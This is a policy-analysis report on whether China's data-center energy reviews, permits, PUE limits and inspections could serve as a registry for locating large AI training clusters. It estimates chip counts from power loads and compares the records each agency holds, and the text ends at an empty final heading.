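# Chinese data center permits, energy approvals and hub siting as a registry of AI computing power

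## What a compute registry would need to record, and who regulates Chinese data centers

A compute registry records where AI chips are, how many there are, who runs them and how much power they draw. The idea comes from AI governance, where people who want to limit the largest AI systems need a way to find the hardware behind them. Companies train those systems on thousands of specialized chips at once, in large buildings with heavy power lines, so the hardware is much easier to count than the software. Chinese agencies already keep some of the same records, though they started most of them for other reasons, such as saving energy and steering construction toward regions with spare power. Developers of large data centers must pass a review of their planned energy use, keep power overhead within limits and connect to a state-run grid. Since late 2024 the government has also registered computing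 facilities directly. Could Beijing use these records to find the machines if it decided to limit large AI training runs?

The relevant machines are training clusters, which are AI chips linked so that they can train one model together. A cluster's size determines what it can be used for. According to 中国信息通信研究院's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study by the research academy of China's industry ministry, training a large general model from scratch requires a cluster of some 10,000 high-end chips with a computing speed in the EFLOPS range. Centers in the range of 100 PFLOPS (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS) are enough for training smaller models, adapting finished ones or running them for users. 北京市人民政府's *名词解释*, a glossary from Beijing's municipal government, equates 1 EFLOPS with about 500,000 ordinary server processors.

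China had 42 clusters of the 10,000-chip class at the end of 2025, according to official figures reported in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026). TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the country had 52 facilities with more than 10,000 AI chips each. The ministry's plan through 2030 calls for some clusters of 100,000 chips or more. The two counts may not measure quite the same thing, since a building can house 10,000 chips without linking them into one cluster. On either count, a limit on the largest runs would currently affect a few dozen sites. Such exact totals suggest that officials can list the sites by name, or at least add up provincial lists.

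### What each entry would have to contain

A registry would need to record each site's location, operator, tenant, chip type and count, power draw and use. The operator and tenant need separate entries because they are often different companies. 上海市经济信息化委's *上海市2026年度重点行业领域节能监察单位名单* (2026), Shanghai's list of sites due for an energy inspection, includes several buildings of GDS, a company that rents out data center space. Those entries give the GDS subsidiary and the building but not the customer. The same list includes a Tencent AI computing center under a company called Shanghai Longrui Information Technology (上海珑睿信息科技), so an official looking for Tencent would find it only through the building's name.

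The registry would need to record the type of chip as well as the number, because 10,000 old chips may do less computing than 3,000 new ones. The record of what the chips are used for would go out of date fastest, because the same chips can be used to train a model one month and to answer users' questions the next, without any change to the building.

These entries serve three separate tasks. Finding a site requires its location, its operator and a power figure, which permit files ordinarily contain. Knowing what the site runs requires the tenant, the chips and their use. Limiting a site requires an official with authority over somebody who can stop the job or cut the power, and a way to check that they did. A system that does one of these well may not do the others well. In August 2026, during the evening peak in northern Hebei, State Grid (the larger of China's two main grid companies)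 invited local computing centers to cut their use, and 11 of them freed more than 100 megawatts in under ten minutes, according to *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (李, 2026). They took part voluntarily, and relieving the grid didn't depend on which jobs they paused, but a limit on training would.

### Power as a stand-in for chips

Chips are small and an owner can move or resell them without changing the building, but their electricity supply is much harder to move. *开展零碳算力设施建设，支撑碳达峰碳中和目标达成* (曹, 2026), an article by an official of the Chinese Institute of Electronics, explains why their electricity use is also easy to measure. Computing facilities run almost entirely on electricity, apart from diesel generators that operators start for tests and emergencies. The facilities draw a lot of power around the clock, at a fairly steady level. Operators already monitor the energy use of each subsystem closely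 because outages are so costly.

Going from chips to megawatts takes two steps. Servers, storage and network equipment together draw the IT load. Cooling and other overhead come on top, and power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures how much: it is the site's total energy divided by the energy of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead at all. So:

site load = number of chips × power per chip, including its share of the server × PUE

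Huawei, for example, sells its Ascend 910C AI chip in a 384-chip system named CloudMatrix 384. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that the whole system draws about 560 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including the host processors, memory and network equipment. A fair value for the PUE is 1.34, the average at China's ultra-large facilities at the end of 2025 according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), which summarizes a government report on the digital economy. A cluster of 10,000 of these chips then needs 10,000 × 1.5 × 1.34 = 20,100 kilowatts, or about 20 megawatts.

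Chinese rules often measure power and energy in other units. A standard rack, the official unit of data center size, equals 2.5 kilowatts of IT equipment, regardless of the number of physical cabinets, so one cabinet of AI servers drawing 40 kilowatts counts as 16 standard racks. Energy thresholds are set in tonnes of coal equivalent (tce), with each kilowatt-hour equal to 0.1229 kilograms of coal if electricity is counted at its own heat content. If only a yearly electricity total is available, dividing it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the average load. The example looks like this in these units, with the chips at full power all year:

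| | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| IT load | 15 MW | 150 MW |
| Standard racks | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Site load at a PUE of 1.34 | 20.1 MW | 201 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 176 million kWh | 1.76 billion kWh |
| The same in tce | about 21,600 | about 216,000 |

An official who has only a meter reading must estimate the number of chips by dividing the site load by the PUE and the power per chip. An error in the PUE has a small effect. With any value between 1.2 and 1.5, a reading of 20.1 megawatts corresponds to between 8,900 and 11,200 chips. An error in the power per chip matters more, because the same reading implies 15,000 chips at 1 kilowatt each but 7,500 at 2 kilowatts. The most serious error is being wrong about whether the building holds AI chips at all, since 20 megawatts of ordinary web servers produce the same reading. Power data is therefore much better for ruling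 sites out than for identifying them. For example, a site that never draws more than 2 megawatts cannot be running 10,000 chips of this kind.

### Who holds which record

No single agency is in charge of data centers. *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the 2024 national plan for greener data centers, assigns decisions about their location to four central bodies, each "according to its duties": the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning body that issued the plan; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also regulates telecom operators; the National Data Administration (NDA); and the National Energy Administration (NEA). Grid companies and local governments hold further records.

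| Body | Main records | What they can contribute to a registry |
|---|---|---|
| NDRC and provincial development and reform commissions | Energy-conservation reviews; the plan for national computing hubs | Location, developer, planned energy use |
| MIIT and its local counterparts | Registration of computing facilities; energy inspections | Operator, size, measured PUE |
| NDA | Monitoring of the national computing network | Computing power, and how much of it is available |
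| NEA and the grid companies | Grid connections; electricity meters | Location, account holder, actual power draw |
| Local governments | Land, subsidies, project files | Owner, intended technology and customers |

The NDRC has the strongest claim to bring these together, because it administers both the NEA and the NDA. MIIT is a separate ministry with its own channels down to the cities. According to Dialogue Earth's *China calls for supervision of energy use and emissions in AI infrastructure*, MIIT added computing facilities to its yearly program of energy inspections in May 2026, alongside steel and cement. 上海市经济信息化委 (2026), the city's commission for industry and information technology, then set out the local work, which includes checking sites above 800 standard racks against energy limits. That threshold equals 2 megawatts of IT load, or about 1,300 chips of the kind in the example,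 so a single-site cluster of 10,000 chips would be more than seven times the threshold.

The NDA runs a platform for monitoring and distributing computing power that reached about 70 percent of the country's AI computing in the summer of 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Progress in Integrated Computing Network Construction* (2026). Grid companies have more basic data from readings at individual sites. China Southern Power Grid, which serves five southern provinces and regions, tracks several hundred data centers as a separate group, according to *财经聚焦丨从前三季度用电量看经济发展新动能* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

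Tenants and chips are the least well recorded items in the table, and local project files are the most likely place to find them. In Shanghai's guidelines for AI computing centers, 上海市经济信息化委 (2025) told applicants to describe each project's scale, function, technical design and intended customers. Such a file could come close to a registry entry, but it describes a plan, and the chips that arrive two years later may be different and serve a different customer. Provinces also do their own counts. Jiangsu had 284 data centers in operation at the end of 2025, with 65.51 EFLOPS of AI computing, according to Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026). That capacity is about 4 percent of the national total.

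### The national totals

At the end of 2025, China had 13.73 million standard racks in operation and 1.59 million PFLOPS of AI computing, according to NDA figures published by CCPIT. 李 reported that China's computing centers used about 170 billion kilowatt-hours that year, or 1.6 percent of the country's electricity.

Chinese data centers used about half the power that their official size implies. At 2.5 kilowatts each, 13.73 million racks come to 34 gigawatts of IT equipment, close to the 32 gigawatts of data center capacity that the consultancy Rystad Energy estimated for the same date, as quoted in Energy Connects' *Rystad*. But the year's 170 billion kilowatt-hours amount to an average load of only 19.4 gigawatts, including overhead. That load is better compared with the racks in place halfway through the year, which numbered 10.85 million, at an average PUE of 1.42, according to 环球网's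 *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025). At full power, those racks would have drawn 38.5 gigawatts, including overhead. Estimating a site's activity from its rack count alone could therefore be wrong by a factor of two.

MIIT publishes a utilization rate, which was 71.4 percent in mid-2026 according to *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (闫, 2026), but it is less clear what the rate measures. The glossary of 北京市人民政府 defines a data center's utilization as the share of its racks in actual use. If MIIT follows that definition, a rack of idle chips counts the same as one running a training job.

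AI computing capacity is growing so fast that the year-end total is already far out of date. MIIT's Xie Cun told a press conference that capacity had reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September 2026, up 146 percent in a year (周 and 赵, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*). MIIT's target for 2030 is 9,800 EFLOPS. The reported growth rate implies about 1,050 EFLOPS in September 2025, so the NDA's figure of 1,590 for December would mean that capacity grew by about half in one quarter and by less than a fifth per quarter since. Many chips may have gone into service at the end of the year, but it is at least as likely that the two agencies count differently.

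A total in PFLOPS also can't be converted into a single chip count. The official figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers (FP16), as 高 noted, and at that precision 1.59 million PFLOPS could be about 2 million Ascend 910C chips or about 5 million of Nvidia's older A100 chips. A registry would therefore have to record the type and number of chips.

The "internet data services" category in China's electricity statistics covers only part of data center consumption. 国家能源局's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026), the NEA's monthly bulletin, lists 89.2 billion kilowatt-hours for the category in the first ten months of 2026, up 40.8 percent. That growth rate implies about 63 billion for the same months of 2025, less than half of what all computing centers would have used at that year's average pace. The rest is presumably counted under other industries, such as when a bank or a manufacturer runs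 its own servers. Southern Grid's figures also differ between the two measures. In the first nine months of 2026, electricity use in its territory grew by 55.1 percent for the internet data services category and by 26.8 percent for the data centers it tracks individually, according to 新华社.

Forecasts differ even more. The NEA expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, about 6 percent of national demand, as 李 reported, while the Rystad estimate in Energy Connects is 289 billion. Rystad also starts from a lower base, 1.2 percent of demand in 2025 compared with the official 1.6 percent. Some of that gap may be because they count different server rooms as data centers.

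## The energy-conservation review that a data center must pass before construction

An energy-conservation review is an official check of how much energy a new project will use and how efficiently. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) designed it for all kinds of construction projects, so a data center goes through the same procedure as a steel mill. The current national rules, NDRC Order No. 31, took effect on 1 September 2025. They cover new buildings, expansions, renovations and technical upgrades, according to UNEP's *Decree of the National Development and Reform Commission*, an entry in a United Nations collection of environmental laws. If a project hasn't passed the review, the developer may not start building it and nobody may operate it once built, according to LexisNexis' legal summary, *NDRC Issues Measures for Energy Conservation Review and Carbon Emission Evaluation*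 (2025).

Provincial governments fill in the details with their own rules, which stay close to the national text and are therefore a good guide to how the national procedure works. Shaanxi's rule, in force since November 2025, cites Order No. 31 by article number for the contents of the energy report, the review criteria and the list of major changes. Guizhou's rule writes out its provisions on these subjects in full, under the same article numbers. Inner Mongolia's wording is nearly the same as Guizhou's, and it keeps a cross-reference to article 18 for major changes, although its own list is in article 19.

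### From the energy report to the decision

Suppose a developer wants to build a site in Inner Mongolia for 10,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which would use about 21,600 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year at full power. Under Inner Mongolia's rule, the developer must first write an energy report or hire a qualified firm to write it. The report describes the project and compares options for its layout, technical processes, energy-using equipment and meters. It gives the expected yearly energy use, in total and by source, including the amount of renewable energy and how the developer will secure it. It also covers carbon emissions, planned savings and the project's effect on the local government's energy and carbon targets.

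Some of the required figures suit a factory better than a data center. For example, the developer must state energy use per unit of product, but the rule doesn't define a data center's product. One developer could report energy use per unit of computing and another per rented rack, and only the first figure would help an official estimate the number of chips.

The developer applies through the region's online platform for investment projects, uploading the government's approval or registration of the investment, the energy report, and a signed promise that the documents are truthful. For a project of this size, city officials file a request and a preliminary opinion through the same platform, so at least two levels of government have a record of the site before construction starts. Shaanxi's officials also require the project's industry code, investment and planned construction dates. The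 industry code would make it easy to find data centers in a database of all projects, though a bank that builds its own server hall may well file under banking.

Inner Mongolia's officials have three working days to list anything missing from the application. They then commission outside experts, who have seven working days to assess the report, not counting the time the developer spends on corrections. The review office has 12 working days to approve or refuse the project, and can take ten more in complicated cases. If these periods run one after another, they total 22 working days for a complete application, or 32 with the extension. The developer pays no fee for the review.

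The reviewers check whether the main equipment meets mandatory efficiency standards, whether the energy figures are accurate and whether the savings measures are workable. The 2024 national plan for greener data centers adds efficiency requirements for new ones, including limits on PUE. None of the criteria concerns what the chips will compute. The reviewers probably do little more than check the developer's figures for consistency, because they have about a month for the whole procedure and there is no building to inspect yet.

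In Shaanxi, the review office must publish information about its decision within seven working days. Inner Mongolia's officials enter each approved project into a separate digital platform for resource conservation, and they regularly collect figures on energy use, efficiency and carbon emissions from operating projects. A registry could draw on both the planned energy use in the approvals and the actual use in the later reports.

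### Starting construction, changing the plan and opening the site

The ban on early construction depends on what counts as a start. In Shaanxi, construction starts when workers break ground for the permanent structure. Clearing the site, laying temporary roads and connecting water and electricity don't count. A project that consists only of buying equipment starts when the equipment is on site and installation begins. Xinjiang's draft rule has a similar clause for projects without building work. If officials treat buying AI servers for an empty hall as an investment project, the company therefore can't avoid the review by arguing that it isn't building anything.

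The rules are less clear about replacing the servers in a working data center. Officials count only the increase in energy use for renovations and upgrades that leave the site, the main processes and the main equipment unchanged. For all other projects they count the total. Suppose an owner replaces ordinary web servers with AI servers at a site with an average load of 10 megawatts, enough for about 5,000 of the Huawei chips, and the load stays the same. If servers are not "main equipment", the increase is zero and the project needs no review. If they are, the full load counts and the province reviews the project. None of the three final provincial rules settles whether servers are main equipment.

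A developer who changes the plan before or during construction must apply to the review office again. The changes that require this are:

- a different developer, site or scale;
- different main production units, energy-using equipment or technical processes;
- a different main product;
- any other major departure from the energy report or the approval.

The office can accept the change or repeat the review. Switching a planned hall from ordinary servers to AI servers would probably count as a listed change, since it changes the equipment and usually the power per rack. A new tenant using the same equipment would not, because the list does not include changes of customer.

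An approval lapses if construction does not start within two years. The 2023 national rule, the predecessor of Order No. 31, also required a new review if a project finished more than two years behind schedule. The final rules of Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Shaanxi have no such requirement. A developer can now start on time, build slowly and keep the approval, even if AI hardware has changed a great deal by the time the servers arrive. The duty to report equipment changes still applies, but it relies on the developer to report them.

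Before the site opens, someone must check that the equipment, energy-saving technology and meters match the approved plan. If the site needs a trial run, the check should normally take place within six months of the start of that run. A developer who builds in phases needs a separate check for each phase. Who carries out the check matters because this is the only step at which an inspector could see the actual machines.

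In Guizhou, the office that approved the project organizes the check or hires a third party to do it. Shaanxi leaves most checks to the owners. City officials handle projects above 100,000 tce that the province reviewed, and the provincial commission is responsible for any that the NDRC reviewed. All other owners check their own sites or hire someone to do it, then file a report within 30 days. The 100,000 tce threshold corresponds to an average load of 93 megawatts, or about 46,000 of the Huawei chips at full power. A training cluster of 10,000 chips could therefore open in Shaanxi without any official checking the machines against the plan.

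### When a site uses more energy than approved

Officials can order the owner of an operating site to correct its energy use if the yearly total is more than 10 percent above the approved level. The example site in Inner Mongolia would exceed that limit at about 23,800 tonnes of coal equivalent (tce) a year, or an average load of 22 megawatts. If its chips already ran at full power all year, adding about 1,000 more would be enough to exceed it.

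Few data centers run at full power. Chinese facilities as a whole draw about half the power that their official size implies. If the developer's report assumed full power and the chips actually averaged half of it, the owner could more than double the number of chips, to about 22,000, before annual energy use exceeded the 10 percent limit. That expansion would itself be a breach because it changes the project's scale, but the electricity meter would not reveal it. The 10 percent rule limits energy use well enough, but it is a weak check on the number of chips unless officials also know how heavily the chips are used.

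### Which level of government reviews a project

A project's expected yearly energy use determines who reviews it. Officials convert electricity to coal at 0.1229 kilograms per kilowatt-hour for every threshold except the highest. The table converts the thresholds to average load and the equivalent number of Huawei chips running at full power, using the same power per chip and PUE as in the earlier example.

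| Yearly energy use | Average load | Huawei chips | What happens at this line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tce | 0.93 MW | 460 | Review becomes compulsory |
| 5,000 tce | 4.6 MW | 2,300 | City review replaces county review in Inner Mongolia and, for most projects, in Shaanxi |
| 10,000 tce | 9.3 MW | 4,600 | Provincial review begins under the national rules |
| 50,000 tce | 46 MW | 23,000 | Zhejiang's draft ends the cities' delegated powers |
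| 500,000 tce, at the higher coefficient | about 190 MW | about 95,000 | The NDRC reviews projects in "key sectors" |

A cluster of 10,000 chips is well inside the provincial range. Even if its developer planned to run it at half power on average, the reported consumption would be about 10,800 tce, still just above the provincial threshold. The national rules therefore send nearly every site that matters for the largest training runs to one of about thirty provincial offices, and the NDRC could ask those offices for a list of them.

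In Shaanxi, if experts raise a project's energy estimate during the assessment to no more than 10 percent above the 10,000 tce threshold, the lower office may still approve it and send a copy to the higher office. A city could therefore approve the half-power project at 10,800 tce if the developer's original estimate was below 10,000. Review offices in Shaanxi's free-trade zone have the same powers as the province, except over projects with high energy use and emissions.

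The differences between provinces are larger for smaller sites. In Inner Mongolia, counties review projects of 1,000 to 5,000 tce and cities review those of 5,000 to 10,000 tce. The regional government can take these powers back from counties and cities that fall behind on their energy targets or do poor reviews. Guizhou has no county reviews. Its provincial offices review data centers from 1,000 tce if the province approved or registered the investment, and its cities review the rest up to 10,000 tce. Guizhou's provincial government can therefore hold the file for a 500-chip site, while in Inner Mongolia a county office may hold the file and pass only summary data upward.

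Zhejiang's draft also moves larger projects down to the cities. The province would keep formal responsibility for projects of 10,000 tce or more but entrust those below 50,000 tce to the cities, which would have to send it a copy of each decision. A city would then review the 10,000-chip site. The provincial government would still learn that the site exists, but the city would hold the energy report and the experts' assessment. The draft also excludes civil buildings, which include offices, so a server hall in an office tower might come under different rules.

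Beijing's municipal government has long reviewed relatively small projects itself. A 2020 city draft assigned it every project of 5,000 tce or more and left those below that threshold to the districts. In December 2025, the city's planning commission (北京市发展改革委) published a new draft to align the local rule with Order No. 31. The new draft adds a carbon evaluation to every energy-conservation review, while Inner Mongolia requires one only for projects with large emissions that could endanger local targets.

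Not all of these texts are in force. Inner Mongolia circulated its draft in late August 2025, and the final rule has applied since 1 September. Shaanxi took comments on its draft until 18 September and issued the final rule on 21 October. Guizhou's rule was final by January 2026. Xinjiang's was still a draft in July 2026, and no final version of the Beijing or Zhejiang draft appears to be public.

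### Does the NDRC review the largest data centers itself?

Until 2025, local offices carried out every review, and the NDRC supervised them and made spot checks. Order No. 31 has the NDRC review the largest projects itself, but summaries of the order differ on which ones. *Carbon evaluation added to energy reviews for investment projects*, from the German-funded program Climate Cooperation China, says the NDRC reviews all projects of 500,000 tce or more. The research firm China Policy's *carbon emissions to be included in energy conservation review system* says it reviews major projects in key sectors, with details to follow. Provincial rules in Inner Mongolia, Guizhou and Zhejiang support the narrower version, since they limit the NDRC's role to "key sectors" and leave the choice of sectors to separate NDRC policy.

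The provincial texts also require a different conversion for the 500,000 tce threshold. Officials must calculate a project's energy use in two ways and take the higher result. One calculation uses the coefficient of 0.1229, and the other counts the coal that power stations burn to generate the electricity, about 0.30 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. At the higher rate, the threshold equals about 1.67 billion kilowatt-hours, or an average load of 190 megawatts. At the lower rate, it would be 464 megawatts.

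The difference between the coefficients matters for the 100,000-chip clusters that MIIT wants built by 2030. At full power, such a cluster would use about 528,000 tce a year at the higher coefficient and 216,000 at the lower. If data centers are a key sector, the cluster would qualify for review in Beijing only at the higher coefficient, and then narrowly.

It is not established whether data centers are among these sectors, and none of the provincial rules names the sectors. In June 2026 the NDRC used a similar term for a plan to upgrade nine "key industries", including steel, cement, oil refining and coal-fired power. China Daily's *Plan eyes energy use, carbon emissions in key industries* (2026) does not list data centers among them, but this is weak evidence because the plan serves another purpose. The order's alternative threshold of 500,000 tonnes of coal a year also suggests that its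 drafters were thinking of heavy industry. But the NDRC's own 2024 plan for greener data centers describes them as one of the areas where energy use is growing fastest, which would be a good reason to include them.

If data centers are on the list, the NDRC receives an unusually detailed file on each of the largest sites. In it, local officials must describe the local industry, existing capacity, market demand and how similar companies are doing, and must state clearly whether they support the project. If data centers are not on the list, a provincial office decides on even the largest cluster, and the NDRC would depend on what the provinces report. The NDRC can still stop accepting applications from a province that is far behind on its energy and carbon targets.

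### Projects that need no review

The order exempts four groups of projects, of which small projects are the most common. If a project will use less than 1,000 tce of energy and less than 1,000 tonnes of coal a year, its developer writes no energy report and receives no formal opinion. A data center burns almost no coal, so only the energy limit matters. That limit corresponds to an average load of 0.93 megawatts.

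Projects too small to need a review still leave a record. In Inner Mongolia, developers submit a declaration through the same online platform as larger projects, giving the company's name and registration code, site, investment, planned dates, main equipment and expected energy use. In Guizhou, owners must also check within a year of opening whether they have kept to what they declared. If a site turns out to use enough energy to need a review, officials can order its owner to correct the situation.

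The second exemption is for industries that the NDRC lists in a catalogue as having simple energy use and little potential for savings. Data centers are unlikely to qualify, since national planners have singled them out for efficiency measures.

Projects involving state secrets leave the fewest records. In Inner Mongolia, their developers write no energy report, submit no declaration and stay off the online platform. Guizhou's rule also keeps them off the platform. A company can't claim this exemption by calling its plans confidential, because only bodies with the legal power to classify information can decide what is secret. Climate Cooperation China describes the exempt projects as "related to national security", a broader category than the one in the provincial texts. A military or intelligence computing center could probably qualify under either wording. The central government might well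 know about such a center through other channels, but the center would not appear in the review files.

The fourth exemption applies in development zones. Local officials can review the energy use of a whole zone and set targets and entry conditions for it. A developer who builds there promises in writing to meet the conditions and doesn't wait for an individual decision. Chongqing's 2024 rule, which the city wrote under the previous national order, requires a zone-wide review for industrial parks and development zones that use 10,000 tce or more. In Inner Mongolia, an assessment for 2021 to 2025 covered about 4,000 hectares of the Horinger New Area, which has several large data centers. The Beijing Municipal Development and Reform Commission also plans to allow written promises in some parts of the city.

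Under the rules of Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, however, a promise can't replace a review by the province or the NDRC. Any site of 10,000 tce or more, including an AI data center, therefore needs an individual decision even inside a zone that officials have already reviewed. Zhejiang's plan to entrust larger projects to its cities could make this limit less clear, because the cities would be acting on the province's behalf.

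### Splitting a project and other offences

The rules forbid developers from splitting or merging projects to avoid a review, for example by presenting one large data center as several small ones that each fall below a threshold. Developers must promise in writing not to do this. If officials discover that a developer obtained an approval this way or with false documents, they cancel it and treat the site as if it had never passed.

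However, the rules don't define when two buildings count as one project. They give no minimum distance between sites, no waiting period between phases, and no guidance on buildings with different owners on the same campus. Some divisions are legal. If a developer bundles projects in several cities under one investment, each city's office reviews the part in its own territory, so one training cluster with halls in two neighboring cities could appear in two separate files.

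If a developer builds or operates a data center without a review, officials order work to stop and set a deadline for correction. A developer who corrects the violation in time receives a certificate but no belated approval. If a production project can't or won't comply, officials can ask the local government to order it closed. They also record violations in a public credit database, and the worst offenders can face penalties from several agencies at once.

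Under the 2023 rule, the maximum fine for building without a review was 100,000 yuan, or about $14,000, and the fine for skipping the acceptance check was between 30,000 and 50,000 yuan. The new rules in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou set no amounts and refer to other laws for fines. A fine of that size would matter little to a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers. A stop order is a much greater threat, because idle chips lose value quickly.

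### What changed from the 2023 rule

The 2023 rule set a lower threshold for sites that run on electricity. It exempted a project only if it would use less than 1,000 tce and less than 5 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. Five million kilowatt-hours equals about 615 tce, so a data center reached the electricity limit first, at an average load of 0.57 megawatts. The 2025 rules replace the electricity limit with a coal limit, so a data center now needs a review once its average load reaches 0.93 megawatts. That raises the threshold from about 280 of the Huawei chips to about 460.

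The electricity test dates back to at least 2010, when the national rule required the most detailed form of energy report for projects using 5 million kilowatt-hours or more. Dropping the test exempts some small server rooms from full review, but they must still declare their energy use, and none could hold more than a small fraction of a 10,000-chip cluster.

An earlier change affected larger sites. The 2016 rule required provincial review of every project using at least 5,000 tce a year, and the 2023 rule raised that threshold to 10,000. This ended compulsory provincial review for sites with an average load between 4.6 and 9.3 megawatts, enough for 2,300 to 4,600 of the Huawei chips. One such site is too small for the largest training runs, but a few linked together would be large enough.

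Under the 2023 rule, an owner whose site used at least 10 percent more energy than approved had to apply for a change to the approval. Under the new provincial rules, officials instead order the owner to correct the excess. The 2023 rule also required provinces to send the NDRC regular reports on reviewed projects and on the energy use of operating ones. UNEP's summary of Order No. 31 also mentions reporting duties and online supervision, so the central government should still be able to assemble a national list without collecting each file.

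### What an official would find in the file

The review file for a data center that has gone through the full procedure gives the developer, exact site, planned size, expected yearly energy use, energy-using equipment and meters. An official could sort the sites by average load and quickly rule out most of them as too small for a 10,000-chip cluster.

The equipment section might narrow the list further. Racks designed for 40 kilowatts or more, or liquid cooling throughout the building, would suggest AI servers, since ordinary web servers rarely need either. But the developer only has to describe equipment in enough detail to explain its energy use and efficiency, so a report could give the number of racks and the power of each without the type or number of chips.

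The report submitted for review doesn't have to name the tenant or the purpose of the computing. The developer often wouldn't know these details, because companies that rent out data center space may apply before they have found a customer, and the customer may bring its own servers. A developer planning a hall for training AI models could submit the same energy figures and equipment list as one planning a hall for running finished models to answer users' questions, and both could pass without telling the review office which kind they were building.

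## Efficiency limits and the inspections that check them

Once an approved data center is running, its operator has to prove that it is efficient enough. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the site's total electricity use to that of its IT equipment. Chinese planners have lowered the maximum PUE they accept several times since 2021, and inspectors check it at working sites. The metering matters more to a compute registry than the ratio does, because operators must measure the IT load separately to calculate PUE, and that load is a much better guide to the number of chips than the building's total load. The inspection forms also cover the purpose of the computing, which the energy-conservation review leaves out.

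### How the limits tightened

MIIT set the first steps in a three-year plan of July 2021. New large data centers had to bring their PUE below 1.35 by the end of that year, as 杨 (2021) reported in *新型数据中心建设强调提高算力与绿色发展*, and below 1.3 by the end of 2023. Sites in cold regions were to aim for below 1.25, according to 中国电子报 (2021), an electronics industry newspaper. "Large" in these plans means at least 3,000 standard racks, or 7.5 megawatts of IT equipment, and "ultra-large" means at least 10,000 racks.

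A second plan from 2021, *贯彻落实碳达峰碳中和目标要求推动数据中心和5G等新型基础设施绿色高质量发展实施方案*, covered data centers and 5G networks. It added a stricter limit for the national computing hubs, the eight regions where the government steers new capacity. The 2024 national plan for greener data centers lowered both limits.

| Plan | Deadline | New large sites | Stricter limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIIT, 2021 | End of 2021 | Below 1.35 | None |
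| MIIT, 2021 | End of 2023 | Below 1.3 | Below 1.25 in cold regions, as an aim |
| National, 2021 | 2025 | Below 1.3 | Below 1.25 in hubs |
| National, 2024 | End of 2025 | 1.25 or less | 1.2 or less in hubs |

The official text of 2024 confirms the figures of 1.25 and 1.2. The 1.25 limit applies to new buildings, expansions and renovations, and the 1.2 limit applies to data center projects in the hubs, with no mention of their size. Some summaries still give the older limits of 1.3 and 1.25, including Uptime Institute's *China* (2025), a briefing from a data center research and certification company. The 2024 deadline has passed, and the plan's goal for 2030 is only for average efficiency to reach an advanced international level. No later national limit with a different number appears to be public, so 1.25 and 1.2 remain the best guide to what a reviewer would require of a new project.

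These limits do little to hold back AI. The 2024 plan directs local governments to speed up energy reviews for AI computing centers that belong to the national AI program. A lower PUE also leaves more of a site's power for chips. If a site has a fixed supply of 20 megawatts and each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, it can run about 9,950 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips at a PUE of 1.34 and about 11,100 at 1.2.

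### The mandatory standard for running sites

Under MIIT's notice of May 2026, local inspectors check computing facilities against mandatory energy limits. In principle, they should cover every company in the listed industries during 2026 and 2027, according to 中国电子报 (2026). Wu reported in *China targets greener AI data centres, heavy industry* that carbon emissions guidelines from the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, also cover data centers.

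The newspaper's summary of MIIT's notice gives no PUE figure. Shanghai's version refers operators to the national efficiency standard for data centers, GB 40879-2021, which has three grades. Current policies call for the second grade or better, which implies a PUE of 1.3 or less, according to Uptime Institute. The third grade is the legal minimum and allows a PUE of up to 1.5. A hub site that promised 1.2 before construction could therefore run at 1.45, well outside its approval, and still meet the mandatory standard.

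Data center inspections predate the 2026 notice. MIIT issued a manual for them in February 2024, and Shanghai included data centers in its 2025 inspection program. The notice mainly widened coverage and put data centers on an equal footing with heavy industry.

### Targets and results

*How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Yuan, 2025) reports that the national average PUE fell from 1.54 to 1.48 in the last year of MIIT's three-year plan, and to 1.42 by June 2025. The 2024 plan's target of an average below 1.5 was easy, since the country had apparently met it before the plan came out.

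Ultra-large facilities averaged a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.34 at the end of 2025. This is well above the 1.25 limit, but it doesn't show whether sites are complying, because the limit applies only to new and rebuilt sites and the average includes older ones. For example, if new and rebuilt sites used 40 percent of the IT electricity at a PUE of 1.25 and older sites used the rest at 1.40, the average would be 1.34 even though every site subject to the limit met it.

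A site can also miss its planned PUE because its halls are half empty. A building designed for 15 megawatts of IT load and a PUE of 1.25 uses 3.75 megawatts for cooling and other overhead at full load. If half of that overhead runs regardless of the load, then at 7.5 megawatts of IT load the overhead falls only to about 2.8 megawatts and the PUE rises to 1.375. This is probably common, because Chinese data centers run far below their official size.

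### How operators measure PUE

*数据中心能效专项监察工作手册* (2024), MIIT's inspection manual, bases PUE on a full year of uninterrupted measurements. The operator may choose among three technical standards but must state which one it used. The manual's forms list three places for meters:

- the low-voltage side of the transformers that bring in grid power;
- the circuits that carry power from backup generators;
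- the output of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS), the battery-backed system that feeds the servers.

The first two together give the site's total electricity use, and the third gives the IT load. For each meter, the operator reports its type, accuracy class and working condition, and whether its calibration is current. The operator then enters each month's total and IT electricity use and the resulting PUE.

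The UPS reading only approximates the IT load. If the UPS also feeds cooling pumps, the reading is too high and the PUE looks better than it is. If some servers draw power straight from the grid, the reading is too low. The forms therefore include a diagram of the site's power distribution, which inspectors use to decide where the meters belong.

Monthly figures hide any event shorter than a month. A training job that ran for ten days would disappear into the total.

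### From IT electricity to a number of chips

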